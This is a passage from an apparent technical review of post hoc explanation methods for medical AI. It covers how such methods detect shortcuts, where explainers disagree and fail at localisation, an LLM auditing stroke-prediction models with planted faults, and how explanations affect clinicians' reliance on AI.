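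| Sound model, tag in image: similarity to a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| No tag in image: similarity between the two models' maps | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but they highlighted it only somewhat less when the model ignored it. Guided backpropagation scored highest in both cases, as expected of a method that picks out visible shapes whatever the model has learned. The methods were poor at showing any reliance on the blurred background.

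The last row represents someone who doesn't suspect a tag and looks only at images without one. A high score there means that the faulty model's maps look normal. Only guided backpropagation scored high. The other methods' maps differed from normal, but those differences could hardly point to a tag that wasn't in the image.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how strongly they would recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among people not warned about possible false cues, the median rating of the faulty models was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds tested. The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the models. Among those who were warned, the median fell to 2 only with TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names.

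LIME helped students notice that a classifier relied on snow, but they could see the snow in the pictures. A doctor would have more trouble noticing that a model relied on a faint blur, or on a tag that didn't appear in the images under review.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected to the similarity measure because it barely separated a perfect heat map from pure noise. On simple artificial images, the two scored 1.000 and 0.965 for finding a known cue. They instead trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models for each cue, then trained a classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of model had produced it. On explanations of models it had not seen, the classifier was right 72 to 83 per cent of the time with heat maps and 80 to 89 per cent with lists of the most influential training images, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.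 With heat maps of images from the affected class without the cue, it was right at least 84 per cent of the time.

The explanations therefore contained information about the fault that people often couldn't see. But the classifier had learned from dozens of models with the same fault, and a hospital facing an unknown fault has no such examples. If a hospital suspects a cue, it can add the cue to ordinary images and see whether the output changes, which is how Adebayo and colleagues identified their faulty models. This test needs only query access to the model and can be done without an explainer.

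### When explainers disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always ran several explainers on the same prediction, and 21 often found that the results conflicted. Nearly all of the interviewees thought the raw scores of different methods could not be compared. They instead looked at which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each pushed the prediction up or down.

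Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures and compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods disagreed more on news articles, where most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same positions. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored patches, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

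The pattern on the COMPAS data suggests that much of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things, not because of error. Plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with the product of gradient and input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The first pair measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in an input, and the second measures how much an input contributed compared with a baseline. Changing the baseline can also reverse a single method's ranking, as it did with the sepsis patient's Shapley shares. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which studies flood detection from radar images, treats different baselines as ways to answer different scientific questions.

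Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement between methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share their main settings, such as the baseline and how they fill in missing inputs. *GRANITE* (2026) looks for regions of the data where explanations agree, and traces disagreement partly to interactions between inputs. The sepsis alarm shows why splitting the data can help. Among patients with low blood pressure, the risk is 0.20 + 0.60*F*, so gradients, Shapley values and an unpenalised LIME copy all give fever an effect of 0.60. The split doesn't resolve disagreements that come from correlated inputs, which *GRANITE* treats as a separate cause.

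Agreement between explanation methods doesn't prove that an explanation is true of the model either. On the log where fever and age coincide, cohort Shapley and a penalised LIME copy fitted to real records both assign credit to age, which the alarm doesn't use. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives developers a way to adjust the level of agreement while training a model, so agreement may reflect their choice of training goal. A model's owner can also deliberately make its explanations misleading.

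Few people resolve these conflicts systematically. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86 per cent of responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or said they did not know what to do.

### What attributions cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under three conditions, popular attribution methods can be useless for predicting how the output would change if one input changed, which is a common use of them.

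1. The method is complete and linear. Complete means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. Linear means that if the model only adds up a separate function of each input, each input's score depends on its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both requirements.
2. The input can vary continuously around the case, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the user cares about.
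3. The model comes from a class rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the neighbourhood with simple bent lines outside it. Neural networks of moderate size qualify.

Suppose a user wants to tell from the scores whether the risk rises or falls with temperature near a patient. Under these conditions, every rule for deciding satisfies

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Here specificity is the chance that a rule is right when the first behaviour is the true one, and sensitivity is the chance that it is right when the second is. Each is taken for the model where that chance is lowest. No rule can guarantee a higher sum of the two than tossing a coin, which gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

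The proof relies on changing the model's outputs outside the neighbourhood. Suppose two alarms use only temperature, and a patient at 39°C is compared with a baseline of 37°C. Both alarms give a risk of 0.20 at 37°C and 0.50 at 39°C, so completeness requires a temperature score of 0.30 for each. In the first alarm, the risk rises steadily, while in the second it peaks at 0.60 at 38.5°C and is falling by 39°C. The score therefore can't show whether a slightly higher temperature would raise the patient's risk, as in the first alarm, or lower it, as in the second.

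Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained neural networks, because a worst-case result might not matter if such models were rare. Using five tabular datasets and three image datasets, they checked whether attributions could predict if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

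The theorem is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's summary of it, which is that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements. Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them, and they reliably describe the effect of a small enough change. If the model is linear, the usual methods recover its behaviour exactly. The Shapley shares remain correct as averages against their baseline, but a patient can't use them to work out which way to change an input.

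Repeated queries to a model can test directly whether changing particular inputs changes its output. Bilodeau and colleagues consider ten inputs, such as the pixels of a watermark, and a model whose output never changes faster than its inputs. About 20,000 queries are enough to detect more than 90 per cent of cases in which a 5 per cent change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1 per cent, with no false alarms. The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of inputs.

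### From the model to the world

Researchers often explain a model to learn about the disease it predicts. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that drawing conclusions about the disease requires further evidence, even when the model is good and the explanation is true of the model.

| What the researcher has established | What it supports | What it leaves open |
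|---|---|---|
| Reliability: the predictions match what happens to patients | Using a prediction as evidence about a similar patient | Why the patient is ill |
| Faithfulness: the explanation matches the model | Saying that the model relies on a feature | Whether the feature plays any part in the illness |
| Both | Saying that a successful predictor relies on the feature | Whether the illness works as the model does |

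Oh and Jin present three cases in which the last gap gets harder to notice each time. In the first, networks that detected a respiratory infection from chest X-rays relied partly on markers showing the left and right sides of the body. Heat maps faithfully showed this, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

In the second case, the false cue accompanies the disease in all the data available for testing. Suppose sick patients lie differently on the X-ray table in every dataset. A model that relies on posture and a model that relies on signs of disease will then make the same predictions, so more testing on such data can't distinguish them. An image of a sick patient lying like a healthy one could, but researchers would have to create it, for example by imaging everyone in one fixed position, and they would need to suspect posture already to know to do this.

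The third case has no false cue. Two models predict every outcome perfectly using different calculations, like the two versions of the sepsis formula, but only one model's calculation matches how the disease produces the outcome. Both models are reliable and both could be explained faithfully, so neither reliability nor faithfulness can identify the one that matches the disease process.

One reply is to build causal knowledge into the model, so that it can work only through known steps of the disease. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation would then describe something real, but they point out that the researchers put that structure there. The model can also still carry out each step in its own way.

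They accept that such explanations can still be useful to science by suggesting how a disease might work, rather than how it does work. Even that suggestion needs support from existing theory, evidence from better-understood systems or a new experiment.

The third case matters less in medicine than the second. A doctor who could perfectly predict the result of every treatment could manage without knowing the mechanism. But hospital records show patients' outcomes under the treatments their doctors chose, and a model can predict those outcomes well without being able to predict what a different treatment would have done.

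## Auditing medical models with post hoc explainers

Developers, hospitals and regulators audit a medical model to find out whether it relies on signs of the disease or on something that merely accompanied the disease in the training data. Researchers call a cue of the second kind a shortcut.

### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-ray models

Early in the pandemic, several groups published neural networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays almost perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, audited such networks and found that they relied heavily on shortcuts. The full study is a chapter of DeGrave's thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024).

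The shortcuts came from how developers had assembled their data. The audit rebuilt a typical dataset, in which every COVID-19 image came from a collection of 408 X-rays, most of them cropped from scientific publications. Nearly all the other images, 112,120 of them, came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two collections therefore predicted the diagnosis. A sepsis alarm would have the same problem if its septic patients all came from one ward and its other patients from another.

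The main network had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from the same collections, but only 0.76 on images from other hospitals. The nine other network designs tested also had a lower AUC on the images from other hospitals.

The drop suggested that the networks used shortcuts, but the team needed explainers to find out which ones. Saliency maps, made with a method related to integrated gradients, sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the markers for the left and right sides of the body, arrows that authors had drawn on published images, and the image edges. The team then trained a pair of image generators to make X-rays from one collection look as if they came from the other. The generators changed the haziness of the lungs, which is a real sign of COVID-19, but they also changed the side markers and the brightness of the borders.

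To confirm these findings, the researchers swapped the side markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without, and compared the effect with that of swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. For the image without COVID-19, the new marker raised the predicted probability from about one in a million to almost 50 per cent, far more than random patches typically did. For the image with COVID-19, the probability was still almost 99 per cent after the swap, so the network was also using other features of that image. Repeating the test on a random sample of X-rays showed that the network generally relied on the markers.

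The team cropped the images to remove the markers and retrained the networks, but performance at other hospitals did not improve. They concluded that the networks had probably switched to other shortcuts, such as the position of the patient's shoulders.

Testing a model at a new hospital can miss shortcuts that also work there. In both of the study's main datasets, men were more likely than women to have COVID-19, and a network of the same design could learn to recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray almost perfectly. This doesn't prove that the COVID-19 networks used sex. The study's conclusion that only a minority of their performance came from signs of disease is therefore reasonable, but it remains an inference.

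Better data helped more than cropping. The researchers trained a network on images with and without COVID-19 from the same hospitals and the same period. It was trained on about a twentieth as many images as a network that used separate collections, but its AUC on outside data was 0.80, compared with 0.70 for the other network. Its saliency maps highlighted the lungs more, although they still showed some attention to shortcuts.

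Developers of the original networks had used explainers too. Several groups published saliency maps for one to three X-rays and reported no shortcuts. DeGrave recommends examining a large sample of images instead, but admits that this takes a lot of work and may require medical knowledge. According to Imaging Technology News, multiple hospitals had deployed at least one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, though it was unclear whether they used it for patient care or only for research.

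### Counterfactual images read by dermatologists

Saliency maps, like LIME's patches, are less useful when a cue covers the whole picture, as colour, texture and lighting can in photographs of skin. In the 2023 paper *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used generated counterfactual images to audit five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes, including two smartphone apps already available to the public.

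For each classifier, the team trained a generator that takes a photograph and a target output. Training rewarded the generator for producing a realistic image that gets the target output from the classifier and from which the generator can reconstruct the original photograph. An earlier version of the technique could also add features that were common in malignant images but irrelevant to the classifier, so the team changed the training to discourage this.

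The generator made two versions of each photograph, one that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. Two dermatologists compared the versions without knowing their labels or which classifier was used. They said which version looked more like melanoma and listed the differences in their own words. After the first 100 pairs, the team grouped these descriptions into standard terms, but the dermatologists could still add new ones.

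The most common difference, seen in most pairs, was that the malignant version had a darker lesion, a cue dermatologists would want a classifier to use. Several classifiers also responded to irregular pigment patterns and to the number of colours in the lesion. Hair, texture and a pink tint in the surrounding skin could each change the prediction too, and some of these cues pushed different classifiers in opposite directions. Darker surrounding skin consistently shifted predictions towards malignant, most prominently in a classifier trained only on images of light skin.

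The last result might mean that the classifiers treat dark skin as a sign of cancer, or that they respond to poor lighting. The generated images cannot show which explanation is right. Either would be a concern, because cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately.

The researchers could check only some of these findings directly. They had no reliable way to add an irregular pigment pattern without changing anything else, but they could shift an image's colour. They did this to 20,260 images, and the results matched what the dermatologists had seen. Making an image pinker shifted the output of a classifier called DeepDerm towards benign and that of the app Scanoma towards malignant.

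An audit of this kind takes a lot of expert time and computing. The 192 photographs and five classifiers made 960 pairs, and the dermatologists needed about half an hour for every 20 pairs, or about 24 hours each. Each of the ten generators took between a week and a month of computing. The team also needed the classifiers' weights, which they extracted from the apps' installation files. Some other developers refused to share theirs.

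Dermatologists can also report only what they notice and can describe. A later method, DREAM, looked for the signals that let models predict demographic attributes from medical images. According to the summary in Stanford's *All Publications*, the signals it identified accounted for about 15 per cent of the models' performance in radiology and 42 per cent in dermatology, leaving most of the performance unexplained.

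### How well heat maps locate disease

Many audits compare a heat map with the area where a radiologist sees disease. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight methods on chest X-rays showing pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) or pneumonia. They treated each map as a pixel-by-pixel prediction of disease. The scores below combine precision, the share of highlighted pixels that are diseased, with recall, the share of diseased pixels that the map highlights. A perfect map scores 1.

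| Source of the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of the areas marked by experts on other patients' X-rays | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The second row uses the same picture for every patient and has no connection to the classifier, yet only XRAI scored significantly higher. A map can therefore get a respectable score just by highlighting where disease usually appears. XRAI located disease best, but it failed the test of randomising the model's weights, so it was a doubtful guide to what the classifier had learned. Arun and colleagues recommend that anyone who wants to locate disease should train a network for that task.

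As with any test of plausibility, a low score may mean that the map is faulty or that it accurately shows the classifier relying on the wrong region.

The same difficulty affects tests on brain scans. In *MRxaI*, Blake, Chockler and colleagues (2023) compared five explainers on a classifier that detects brain tumours in MRI slices. They measured each explanation's overlap with a radiologist's outline using the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas.

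| Explainer | Access it needs | Average Dice coefficient | Average number of separate patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | Queries | 0.10 | 2.6 |
| LIME | Queries | 0.16 | 2.4 |
| SHAP | Queries | 0.27 | 12.0 |
| Grad-CAM | Model internals | 0.33 | 9.1 |
| ReX | Queries | 0.42 | 1.5 |

ReX hides parts of an image to find a small area that alone is enough for the classifier to report a tumour. Its results show that an explainer can match or beat Grad-CAM without access to a model's internals. The team used default settings for nearly everything, so careful tuning might change the ranking.

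All five explainers selected pixels that were enough for the classifier to report a tumour, even when those pixels barely overlapped the tumour. A low Dice coefficient may therefore reflect how the classifier behaves, at least on scans with most of the image hidden. Blake and colleagues also note that a tumour can distort other parts of the brain, so useful evidence may lie outside the radiologist's outline. They argue that this classifier had to rely on the tumour's brightness because it saw only single slices.

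Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, checked whether the hottest point of a Grad-CAM map fell inside the diseased area. On 520 findings from Stanford Hospital, it did 57.5 per cent of the time for a convolutional network and 38.1 per cent for a vision transformer, a newer type of image model. Radiologists asked to mark the most representative point placed it inside the diseased area 88.8 per cent of the time.

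Results vary widely with the type of disease. The convolutional network's maps found an enlarged heart in 96 per cent of cases at the hospital that supplied its training data, but thickening of the lung's lining in only 5 per cent of cases in Vietnam. *XBench* (2025) used 36 findings and 12,601 cases to test seven models that link images with text. Training on medical images helped with large, well-defined findings, but the models still did poorly on small or diffuse ones.

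Results are better for some tasks. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell in the right place 91 per cent of the time on 912 CT images. The lesions the maps missed were typically faint or under 3 millimetres across.

### Heat maps as warnings of error

A hospital could tolerate imprecise heat maps if an unusual map reliably indicated a wrong prediction. Testing this requires comparing maps from correct and wrong predictions, but developers often check only the correct ones. For *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians reviewed the heat maps of 100 correctly classified images and found that 95 per cent matched the expected area at least partly.

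Chapagai and colleagues trained two models on X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47 and 66 per cent of the findings the models reported were false alarms, so a good warning of these errors would have been valuable.

Each map's score was the share of its total that fell on the chest, divided by the share of the image that the chest covered. If the chest covers 60 per cent of the image and contains 90 per cent of the map's total, the score is 90/60 = 1.5. A map spread evenly over the image scores 1.

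At the original hospital, a correct report from the convolutional network had a higher map score than a false alarm only 48 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. The model's confidence, measured as the distance between its output and the decision threshold, was higher for the correct report 65 per cent of the time. In Hanoi the map score improved to 62 per cent, but confidence was still better at 69 per cent.

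Combining the two measures didn't help. Across both models and all the hospitals, adding the map score improved error detection by at most 0.011, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. A detector fitted at the original hospital treated a map concentrated on the chest as a slight sign of error. In Hanoi, predictions with such maps were more often correct, so adding the map score made the detector worse there.

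The score is crude, since a map centred on the wrong lung would do well. A finer measure would require knowing where the disease is, which a hospital does not know when it needs a warning that a prediction may be wrong. The maps passed the randomisation test, so they depended on what the models had learned, but they didn't show which predictions were wrong.

### A language model audits stroke predictions

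Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested heat maps on faulty models. Similarly, in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted faults in models trained on data from real patients and asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, to audit them.

The data came from the International Stroke Trial, which recorded 25 inputs such as age, blood pressure and loss of speech. The researchers trained models on 11,749 patients and kept 7,686 later patients for testing. They used four types of model (logistic regression, explainable boosting machine, boosted trees and neural network) to predict two outcomes: death within six months, and death or dependency at six months. This gave eight clean models, each with three faulty copies, for a total of 32.

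One copy underestimated the risk of a subgroup, such as women with a particular kind of stroke. Another reversed the effect of a known risk factor. The third added a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary value, such as a blood pressure of 159. Liu and Yang measured most of these faults in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of the outcome. The subgroup fault subtracted 1 from the log-odds, which would reduce a 20 per cent risk to about 8 per cent.

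GPT-6 Astra could send invented patients to a model and see its predictions, but could not see the model's internals. It audited each model three times, with a median of 12 calls to its calculation tool per audit. Each call could query the model about many patients. It was told to look for problems of these three types, but not that anyone had planted faults. A program judged the answers by rules the researchers had fixed beforehand.

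In each audit, GPT-6 Astra produced a formula that approximated the model's log-odds. These formulas accounted for an average of 97.6 per cent of the variation in the models' outputs (a mean *R*² of 0.976), compared with 95.9 per cent for simpler surrogates that the researchers fitted by a standard method. The typical error in log-odds was 0.126 for GPT-6 Astra's formulas and 0.186 for the simpler surrogates, or about 2 and 3 percentage points for a patient with a 20 per cent risk. For two neural networks, access to the weights raised the average variation accounted for only from 94.7 to 95.1 per cent.

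The better copies were longer, with a median of 128 terms against 42. That is too many to keep in mind, so by the usual standard such a formula isn't interpretable. It is still easier to read than its length suggests, because 21 of the 25 inputs are yes-or-no and each needs only one term of its own. Most of the remaining terms describe the nonlinear effects of age and the other three numerical inputs, which a reader could view as four curves. The 25 or so products of two inputs are harder to read because they make the effect of one input depend on another.

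A doctor could use the formula to look up how a model treats age, but not to follow a whole prediction. Liu and Yang say that people can test this description, but that a clinician can't read it at a glance. A testable description may be enough for a regulator. The 42-term version is also too long for a doctor at the bedside, so finding a much shorter account matters more than the small gain in fidelity.

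GPT-6 Astra found the planted fault in 69 of 72 audits. All three failures involved the same model, in which the researchers had reversed the weakest of the chosen risk factors. The repeated audits of each model either all found the fault or all missed it, so the effective sample size is 24 models, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate is 80 to 99 per cent.

A program that the researchers wrote for this task found all 24 faults. It had an advantage because the researchers knew which types of fault to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors. GPT-6 Astra had to supply that medical knowledge itself. Its instructions also named the types of fault, so the experiment does not show how well it would find an unexpected type.

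GPT-6 Astra reported 1,132 problems, and the program could check 1,089 of them against the models. Sixty per cent of those failed the check, though the researchers had expected at most 10 per cent to fail. A reported jump or subgroup passed only if its average effect was at least 0.25 in log-odds, enough to raise a 20 per cent risk to about 24 per cent. A claim that a risk factor worked in the wrong direction passed only if the factor lowered the risk on average.

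A true report can fail a check of this kind. In the sepsis alarm, fever adds 0.60 to the risk of patients with low blood pressure and 0.20 to the risk of the others. If all combinations are equally common, the average is 0.40, so a check that required an average of 0.50 would reject a correct statement about the half of patients with low blood pressure. Liu and Yang re-examined the failed reports to find out why they had failed.

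| Result of checking the model | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the original check | 434 | 40% |
| Present on average, but too small to pass | 412 | 38% |
| True for at least 5 per cent of patients, but not on average | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Nearly all the reports in the second row were of small jumps in tree-based models, whose outputs always move in steps. The median size was 0.15, which would raise a 20 per cent risk to about 22.5 per cent. Most of the failed reports therefore described something real that probably didn't matter. The researchers chose these categories after seeing the results and set no minimum size for the second, so the table makes GPT-6 Astra look better than the original test did.

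The long lists would still be a burden for a hospital. In the faulty models, GPT-6 Astra almost always listed the planted fault first. But it also reported problems in 21 of 24 audits of clean models, and in 11 of those 21 the program could not find the first problem listed in the model. A hospital doesn't know in advance whether its model is faulty, so it can't simply trust the top of the list.

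GPT-6 Astra also listed relationships in the clean models that medical knowledge would not predict. Of 601 such relationships, 11 per cent held in the later patients, compared with 6 per cent of random pairs of inputs. A relationship held if a regression with all the other inputs found a clear effect in the stated direction. A conventional statistical search found 101 relationships, and 28 per cent of them held.

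The researchers made the comparison fairer by first discarding relationships that failed the same test on the training data. The success rates were then 33 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 30 per cent for the statistical search, and most of the relationships that survived were the same. A faithful account of a model includes the noise the model has learned, so a hospital should test a surprising pattern on new patients before treating it as a medical discovery.

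### What an audit needs beyond an explainer

Regulators had less need for audits of this kind when devices used explicit rules, which neural networks lack. The ImageChecker M1000, which the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 1998, searched mammograms for clusters of at least three bright spots and for lines spreading from a common point. DeGrave notes that developers sometimes described such rules in their applications, so a reviewer could judge whether they made medical sense.

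An auditor therefore has to test an explainer's suggestions on the network itself, as the COVID-19 and dermatology teams did by editing images. The stroke audit shows that auditors should also decide in advance how large an effect must be to count as a problem.

Auditors also need patients' outcomes from the hospital that will use the model. When Chapagai and colleagues moved their convolutional network to Stanford, it still gave patients with fluid in the lungs higher scores than most others. But with the original decision threshold, the share it detected fell from 42 per cent to under 1 per cent. A hospital could correct much of this by resetting the threshold if it had compared the model's predictions with its own diagnoses, but a heat map would not have shown that the threshold was wrong.

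## What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

An explanation can describe a model accurately without improving clinicians' decisions. To measure its effect, researchers compare clinicians working alone, with the AI's output, and with both the output and an explanation. The output-only condition is essential because the output often helps by itself. Without this condition, researchers would attribute the output's effect to the explanation.

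Researchers also need separate scores for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong. Suppose nurses assess 100 patients for sepsis, the alarm is correct for 80 of them, and the hospital tries two explanations, A and B.

| What the nurses see | Correct when the alarm is right (80 patients) | Correct when the alarm is wrong (20 patients) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient only | 60 | 14 | 74 |
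| Patient and alarm | 68 | 10 | 78 |
| Patient, alarm and explanation A | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Patient, alarm and explanation B | 68 | 12 | 80 |

The totals for A and B are the same, but A makes the nurses follow the alarm more often whether or not it is right, while B helps them catch its mistakes. If the alarm is right about only 60 patients in 100 at another hospital and the nurses there react in the same way, they will be correct about 65 patients with A and 75 with B, compared with 73 with no alarm. At the first hospital, nurses who always followed the alarm would have been correct about 80, so neither explanation made the nurse and the alarm together more accurate there than the alarm alone.

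Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Many medical estimates are numbers that are never exactly right, so Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, define it by comparing the model's accuracy with the clinician's. Reliance is appropriate if the clinician relied on the model when it was more accurate than the clinician, or did not rely on it when it was less accurate. Over-reliance is relying on the model when it is less accurate, and under-reliance is not relying on it when it is more accurate. All three terms describe behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, and a doctor can trust a model without following it in a particular case.

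In a 2023 JAMA study, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0 per cent. An ordinary model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with a heat map. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with a heat map. The 2.2-point difference that heat maps made with the biased model was small enough to be chance.

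### What an explanation adds to the output

Three smaller studies each tested the same clinicians under all three conditions. The neurosurgeons' results come from a systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), and the insulin results from *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026).

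| Clinicians and task | Measure | Alone | With AI output | With output and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 neurosurgeons, 25 brain MRIs | Correct diagnoses | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| 10 clinicians, age of a fetus from 65 ultrasound images | Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| 8 clinicians, insulin doses in 40 cases | Average error | 1.14 units | 1.01 units | 0.89 units |

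Adding the explanation, the last step, made no statistically significant difference in any of the three. Because it always came last, any benefit from practice would have made it look more helpful. If all 35 neurosurgeons read all 25 scans, their gain of 0.8 percentage points amounts to seven readings out of 875. Their explanation was a saliency map, and 31 per cent of the decisions they changed because of it were changed for the worse.

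Small samples can also hide real benefits. In the insulin study, the explanation reduced the error by about as much as the AI's dose had. Neither reduction was statistically significant by itself, but the combined reduction was.

In the ultrasound study, Nicolson and colleagues built the explainer into the model instead of adding it post hoc. The model estimates the age of a fetus by comparing parts of the scan with parts of its training images, and it displays those parts to the clinician. The weak result is therefore hard to attribute to a separate explainer that described the model inaccurately.

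Reactions also varied widely around the average. With explanations, one participant's agreement with the model rose from 49 to 98 per cent of images, while another's fell from 97 to 69 per cent. Some participants' estimates got worse. Age, experience and prior opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit, although those who said afterwards that the explanations had helped did tend to improve. Participants became slightly more confident, but their trust in the model did not change significantly, and neither did their appropriate reliance on it, which went from 65.8 to 69.2 per cent. One said that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Losing interest was a mistake, because the model's average error was only 9.4 days.

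The insulin explainer has been in use at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai since December 2022. It gives Shapley-style scores to single inputs and pairs of inputs. Constraints added by He and colleagues push the scores towards medical knowledge. A panel of specialists judged 74.3 per cent of the items fully correct with the constraints, compared with 52.5 per cent without them.

However, the panel judged the explanations by medical knowledge, not by how accurately they described the model. In one case, the original explanation showed a pair of records, a reduced insulin dose and a subsequent rise in blood sugar, as lowering the next dose. Doctors know that this makes no sense, and the constraint made the effect positive without changing the model. If the model really had lowered the dose for that reason, the constrained explanation hid a fault from the doctor. Choosing explanations for their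 plausibility carries this risk, and a study of doctors' accuracy will not reveal the problem when the model's doses are mostly good.

He and colleagues also kept the AI's doses but secretly replaced the explanations with shuffled ones in ten cases. The benefit of the system shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for junior doctors. The measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so part of the loss may simply reflect doctors reasonably becoming less confident when the explanations made no sense. Still, the test shows that the doctors were reading the explanations and that a bad explanation can make good advice less useful.

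### Good advice that doctors reject

Explanations did better in a larger study of brain scans. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked 125 participants to look for bleeding in 50 head CT scans. Each participant read every scan three times, in separate sessions: without AI, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction plus annotations on the scan. The order was random, so practice did not systematically favor any condition.

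The Lancet Digital Health has since published the trial, and *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results. Fifty of the participants were radiologists and 75 were other physicians or trainees. The AI was right in 80 per cent of cases. When it was right and came with annotations, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI, which would raise a reader's accuracy from 70 per cent to about 81 per cent. That increase includes the benefit of the prediction. The annotations themselves reduced under-reliance on the AI and improved performance, particularly on the harder cases with bleeding.

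Gaube and colleagues found that rejecting correct advice did more damage than accepting incorrect advice. This result depends partly on how often the AI was right. If the AI gives correct advice 40 times and incorrect advice 10 times, a reader who rejects 10% of the correct advice makes four errors, while a reader who accepts 30% of the incorrect advice makes three. If the AI were wrong often enough, accepting incorrect advice would cause more errors.

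Under-reliance is common elsewhere too. *Calibrating Reliance* reports simulations in six diagnostic settings, from knee MRI to heart traces, in which more than 300 medical professionals made a decision and then saw the AI's. Their accuracy rose by only 2 points on average. Appropriate reliance stayed well below 50 per cent, and ignoring good advice was a more frequent and more harmful mistake than following bad advice.

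Part of the reason may be that doctors combine evidence badly. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, in a working paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), found that radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own and overlooked how much the two overlap. If a radiologist and a model both rely on the same shadow on an X-ray, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent opinions would be. The researchers conclude that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case either to a radiologist or to the AI than to both.

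Skin cancer studies show that explanations can improve clinicians' accuracy as well as their confidence. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) presented a system that points to features dermatologists already use. Its explanations increased dermatologists' trust in the system and confidence in their own diagnoses, but not their accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were significantly more accurate with explanations than with the AI's predictions alone. Senoner and colleagues (2024) found that heat maps improved radiologists' performance by 4.7 percentage points compared with an AI that gave no explanation.

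### Bad advice that doctors accept

Results are worse when the AI is wrong. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Heat maps, with or without numerical details, did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect suggestions. The explanations were designed by hand, so a technical defect in an explainer cannot account for the failure.

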